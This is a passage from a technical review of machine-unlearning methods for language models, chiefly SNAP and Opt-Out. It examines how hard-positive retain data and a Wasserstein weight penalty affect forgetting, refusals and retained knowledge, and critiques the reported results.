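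Their own remedy is to unlearn first and then train a new or heavily damaged copy of the model to imitate the result. In their small-scale tests, the most thorough version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data did, and it used 60–80% as much computing as the retraining. Few developers could do that much computing for each deletion request.

### Forgetting first, then refusing

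Methods that remove knowledge can leave a model producing gibberish, a problem SNAP was built to solve. NPO, for example, trains a model what not to say without giving it anything to say instead. Choi, Rim and colleagues list this among the limitations of *Opt-Out* and suggest adding "I don't know" training back. Users would then learn from the refusal why they are not getting an answer, but a different part of the training would have to remove the knowledge.

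Gu and colleagues found support for this division of labour. They combined RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations when it reads the unwanted material, with a second step that steers those activations towards the pattern seen when the model declines a question it can't answer. The combined method, ReVa, cut Zephyr's multiple-choice accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.7% to 30.6%, not far above guessing. The model refused 60.9% of the open questions, and refused 45.4% twice in a row. Without the scrambling step, accuracy stayed at 64.7% and the model refused only 2.4% of the questions. But under repeated questioning, ReVa's refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth.

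Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, trained models that take both images and text to forget and to refuse at the same time, using a separate loss for each. Their forgetting loss is a form of NPO that penalises only the words carrying the fact, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". For the refusals, a frozen copy of the model receives an instruction that the information is unavailable, and the model in training learns to reply as the copy does. The researchers block the forgotten words from the copy's predictions so that the model in training can't relearn them.

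The experiments tested SNAP on invented people with photographs and biographies. On Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the people to be forgotten fell from 49.17% to 1.67%, while accuracy on the people to be kept rose from 42.20% to 43.97%. The replies to open questions no longer overlapped with the true answers.

The 1.67% accuracy is suspiciously low. A model that had only lost the facts would score higher by guessing, so if this one had to choose an option, it was avoiding the correct one. Chen and colleagues warn against this because an answer that a model always avoids can be recovered. The forgetting also carried over unevenly to a separate test set. Accuracy there fell to 7.50% on the 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 60.83% to 40.00% on the 8-billion-parameter version and from 41.67% to 35.83% on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

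## Do the hard positives and the Wasserstein term work as claimed?

SNAP uses hard positives in the retain set and a Wasserstein penalty on weight changes to guard against harm beyond its target. The evidence for the hard positives is much stronger than the evidence for the penalty.

### Training without the hard positives

When Choi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on refusals alone, it refused every question about Peter Parker or the rest of Marvel, and 98% of the general questions. With the hard positives added, it answered nearly all of the Marvel questions and four-fifths of the general ones.

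So the model needs some normal answers to learn from, but they might not have to be about Marvel. To test this, the researchers replaced the hard positives with general questions. The model then kept answering general questions but not Marvel ones. SNAP reports this comparison only as a chart, without the numbers.

*Opt-Out* reports scores from a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B. The general data were 50,000 instructions from a public collection, and the closely related data were questions about people linked to the target on Wikipedia. It averages the scores over several unlearning methods, including IDK training (fine-tuning on "I don't know" replies).

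| Retain data | Forget Quality | Retain Quality | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 0.9 | 42.3 |
| General instructions | 80.6 | 5.2 | 58.9 |
| General instructions and linked people | 80.9 | 46.0 | 62.3 |

The original model had a Retain Quality of 51.2 and a benchmark average of 64.7. General instructions brought back most of the benchmark performance, but Retain Quality recovered only with the questions about linked people.

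The jump from 5.2 to 46.0 probably exaggerates the difference. Retain Quality is a harmonic mean of six measurements, three on linked people and three on general material. If five of the measurements were 50 and the sixth was 1, Retain Quality would be about 5.5.

The overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers is easier to interpret. IDK training without retain data cut it from 61.4% to 1.0% for linked people and from 47.7% to 1.7% for general instructions. With both kinds of retain data, the overlap was 58.3% and 34.2%, respectively. NPO with the same data had a 35.6% overlap on general instructions, so refusals probably don't explain the remaining loss. Adding general questions to SNAP's retain set is the obvious way to raise its low TA.

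In both papers, the test questions came from the same pool as the retain set, so the results provide little evidence about related people whom the developer left out of that set. When SNAP's target was Bill Gates, for example, the researchers trained and tested on the same twenty people and organisations.

### Related topics or similar wording?

Hard positives resemble the forget set in wording as well as topic. One of *Opt-Out*'s forget-set questions asks how many Ballon d'Or awards Cristiano Ronaldo has won, and a retain-set question asks the same about Lionel Messi. SNAP's prompts for generating the two sets are also nearly identical. Neither paper's results can show whether the related topic or the similar wording protects the model.

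Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, separated the two. They had Llama-3-8B unlearn ten famous people, using 150 questions, and tested it on three groups of questions it should still answer:

- questions about people linked to the targets, such as Emma Watson when the target is J. K. Rowling;
- questions about people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain;
- questions about other subjects with wording like that of the forget set, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

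To measure how alike two questions were, the researchers had GPT-4o mask the names and dates, then counted the single-character edits needed to turn one question into the other. They divided this count by the length of the longer question and subtracted the result from 1. Similarly worded questions had to score at least 0.75 against the forget set, and questions in the other two groups had to score 0.4 or less. The researchers kept only questions that the model could answer before unlearning.

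The table shows what percentage of its original performance the model lost on each group when the researchers used no retain data. Performance is the average of four measurements, including overlap with the true answer and the true answer's probability.

| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| IDK training | 72 | 74 | 77 |
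| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 |

Under every method, performance fell most on similarly worded questions. But for IDK training, the closest of these methods to SNAP, the gap between question groups was only three to five points, and performance collapsed in all of them. This fits the SNAP result, in which a model trained on refusals alone refused nearly everything. The damage also extended beyond questions about people, as IDK training reduced performance by 86% to 91% on similarly worded questions about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products.

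The real cause may be the kind of fact a question asks for rather than its wording, since questions with the same wording usually ask for the same kind of fact, such as a date of birth. When Chang and Lee had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions, a gap of about two points remained under IDK training, which suggests that the kind of fact also matters.

They report the same pattern on TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors, but their printed figures show the opposite for most methods. IDK training reduced performance by 64% on similarly worded questions and 71% on the comparison group, and gradient ascent reduced it by 35% and 42%. Either the text is wrong or the table's columns are swapped. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers better support. It argues that a shared topic doesn't fully explain why forgotten facts return after further training, and points to similar sentence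 structure.

Chang and Lee then used each group as retain data. The scores here are averages over the four unlearning methods, with the ordinary next-token loss that SNAP uses. On similarly worded questions, the model scored 0.41 with similarly worded retain data and 0.30 with data on linked people. On questions about linked people, the data on linked people did slightly better, at 0.35 against 0.33. All these scores are far below the original model's 0.77 on similarly worded questions and 0.71 on questions about linked people.

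IDK training did poorly with every retain set, scoring at most 0.26 in any group. This is hard to reconcile with the SNAP and *Opt-Out* experiments, where a retain set prevented most of the damage. Chang and Lee's basic recipe for IDK training made only two passes over 150 questions. The model may learn to refuse before it learns which people to refuse to discuss, in which case longer training would have helped. In Chang and Lee's test without retain data, IDK training also lowered performance on linked people by about 1.4 points for every point it lowered performance on the forget set, compared with 0.7 for NPO. Their set-up is therefore a poor guide to what SNAP does.

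The choice of retain data made less difference in *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), which tested gradient ascent with two retain losses. Replacing Wikipedia data from an earlier method with data about the target's neighbours raised the score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.564 to 0.584 with one loss and from 0.603 to 0.616 with the other. These gains are modest, but neither comparison involved refusals, which seem to spread more easily.

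Hard positives clearly help, but perhaps not only because of their topic. Chang and Lee's results are no reason to drop them, because the questions where performance fell most in their experiment resembled the forget set in both wording and topic, and SNAP's hard positives include many such questions. A developer could improve on SNAP by adding similarly worded questions about unrelated people, along with general instructions.

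### What the Wasserstein term measures

If the weights form points $\theta_i$ after training and $\theta_{\text{init},j}$ before it, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets is

$$W_p(\theta,\theta_{\text{init}})=\left(\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert\theta_i-\theta_{\text{init},j}\rVert^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

$\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of mass that moves from old point $j$ to new point $i$. The minimum is over all plans that use up the mass at every old point and supply the right amount to every new one. $p$ sets how heavily long moves count.

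Finding the best plan for $n$ points takes memory that grows as $n^2$ and time that grows as $n^3\log n$, which is infeasible for billions of weights. Choi and colleagues instead use the sliced Wasserstein distance. They project every point onto a random direction, which turns each point into a single number. They then find the best plan by sorting the old and new numbers and pairing them in order. The penalty is the average over several random directions.

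This measure ignores which weight holds which value. Suppose a model has three weights, each a separate point, and training changes them from (1, 2, 3) to (3, 1, 2). The Wasserstein distance is 0 because both sets sort to 1, 2, 3. The Euclidean distance, which compares each weight with its own earlier value, is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2+1^2}\approx 2.45$. A neural network uses each weight in a particular place, so this change could completely alter what the model does, and the Wasserstein term would not penalize it.

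This follows from the formula, but its practical importance depends on how the researchers turn weights into points. Neither *Opt-Out* nor the guide to its released code explains this. If each weight were a point, the numbers would already lie on a line and slicing would be unnecessary, so the points are probably larger groups, such as the rows of a weight matrix. Reordering the rows would then incur no penalty, whether or not the next layer's weights were reordered to match. If they were, the reordering would be harmless because the network would compute the same thing. The paper's analysis of the computation required adds to the confusion, because it bases the amount needed for sorting on the length of the input text, which is unrelated to the number of weights.

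Choi, Rim and colleagues hypothesise that the penalty allows large changes to weights that matter for unlearning and limits changes to weights that matter for retention. But the Wasserstein distance depends only on the old and new weights, so it can't distinguish between these two groups. That information comes from the losses on the forget and retain sets, as it would with any other penalty.

### What the penalty did in the tests

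Choi and colleagues ran SNAP on Llama-2 with and without the term.

| SNAP on Llama-2 | UA | RA | TA | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the term | 95.0 | 93.1 | 71.9 | 53.55 |
| With the term | 94.0 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.36 |

The Wasserstein term's 8.3-point gain on TA is useful because it reduces refusals of general questions from 28% to 20%. The researchers report no spread for the run without the term. If its scores varied as much as SNAP's over three runs, the gain would be about two and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The benchmark average is slightly lower with the term, so there is no sign that the term protects the model's underlying abilities.

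Any penalty on changes to the weights might reduce refusals. The Euclidean penalty raised TA further, to 95.0, but UA fell to 60.8. A weaker Euclidean penalty would presumably give a result between that one and the one with no penalty, perhaps close to SNAP's. The researchers report only one strength, $\lambda = 0.1$, so their results don't rule this out.

The same problem affects the larger comparison in *Opt-Out*, which tried five distances on Llama-3.1-8B. Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of all the weight changes, Chebyshev distance is the largest single change, and cosine distance measures how far the weight vector turns.

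| Penalty | Forget Quality | Retain Quality | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (NPO with retain data) | 82.6 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Wasserstein | 87.8 | 46.6 | 63.3 |
| Chebyshev | 86.3 | 45.4 | 62.2 |
| Cosine | 81.6 | 45.8 | 62.8 |
| Euclidean | 81.5 | 46.2 | 63.0 |
| Manhattan | 47.0 | 50.9 | 64.6 |

These distances have very different scales. If each of eight billion weights changed by 0.00001, the Manhattan distance would be 80,000, the Euclidean distance about 0.9 and the Chebyshev distance 0.00001. With the same $\lambda$ for each distance, the Manhattan penalty would overwhelm the rest of the loss. Forget Quality under Manhattan was barely above the original model's 45.5, which the researchers attribute to an excessively strong penalty. A fair test would tune $\lambda$ separately for each distance.

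The Chebyshev result also suggests that the scores may be noisy. This penalty acts only on the weight that has changed most, or on one weight per layer if the researchers applied it layer by layer. It should hardly affect training, yet Forget Quality was 3.7 points higher than with no penalty. If that difference is due to chance, the Wasserstein term's gain of 5.2 points is not very impressive. The researchers averaged the scores over five target people but don't report the spread.

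The results on Phi-3.5-mini are more favourable. Adding the Wasserstein term to NPO raised Forget Quality from 67.5 to 76.5, with almost no change in Retain Quality or the benchmarks. Nearly all the gain on both models comes from the truth ratio.

The researchers also tested the Wasserstein term on TOFU, comparing each unlearned model with one never trained on the invented authors. In their statistical test, a high p-value means that the two models' truth ratios are hard to tell apart. Adding the term to NPO raised the p-value from 0.11 to 0.87 on Llama and from 0.71 to 0.87 on Phi. This is the best evidence for the term, but NPO alone already passes the usual threshold of 0.05 on both models, and on Llama the retention score fell from 46.1 to 40.6 when the term was added.

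It is still unclear why a penalty on changing the weights would make a model forget more. In SNAP, the penalty slightly reduced refusals about the target and improved the handling of other questions. In Opt-Out, it increased forgetting and left retention on ELUDe about the same. Opt-Out stopped training early if performance fell, so the penalty might have allowed longer training by making it more stable, but the researchers don't report how long each run lasted. *Machine Unlearning under Retain–Forget Entanglement*, a 2026 conference paper, also uses a Wasserstein distance to protect material related to the forget set. Its method has two stages and differs from SNAP's in other ways, so its results can't show whether SNAP's version works.

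*Opt-Out* reports IDK training with the retain data, but not with the Wasserstein term added. That experiment would help test the term. The paper's released code allows users to combine IDK training with related retain data, general instructions and the Wasserstein term, which would be close to running SNAP on newer models with a better retain set.
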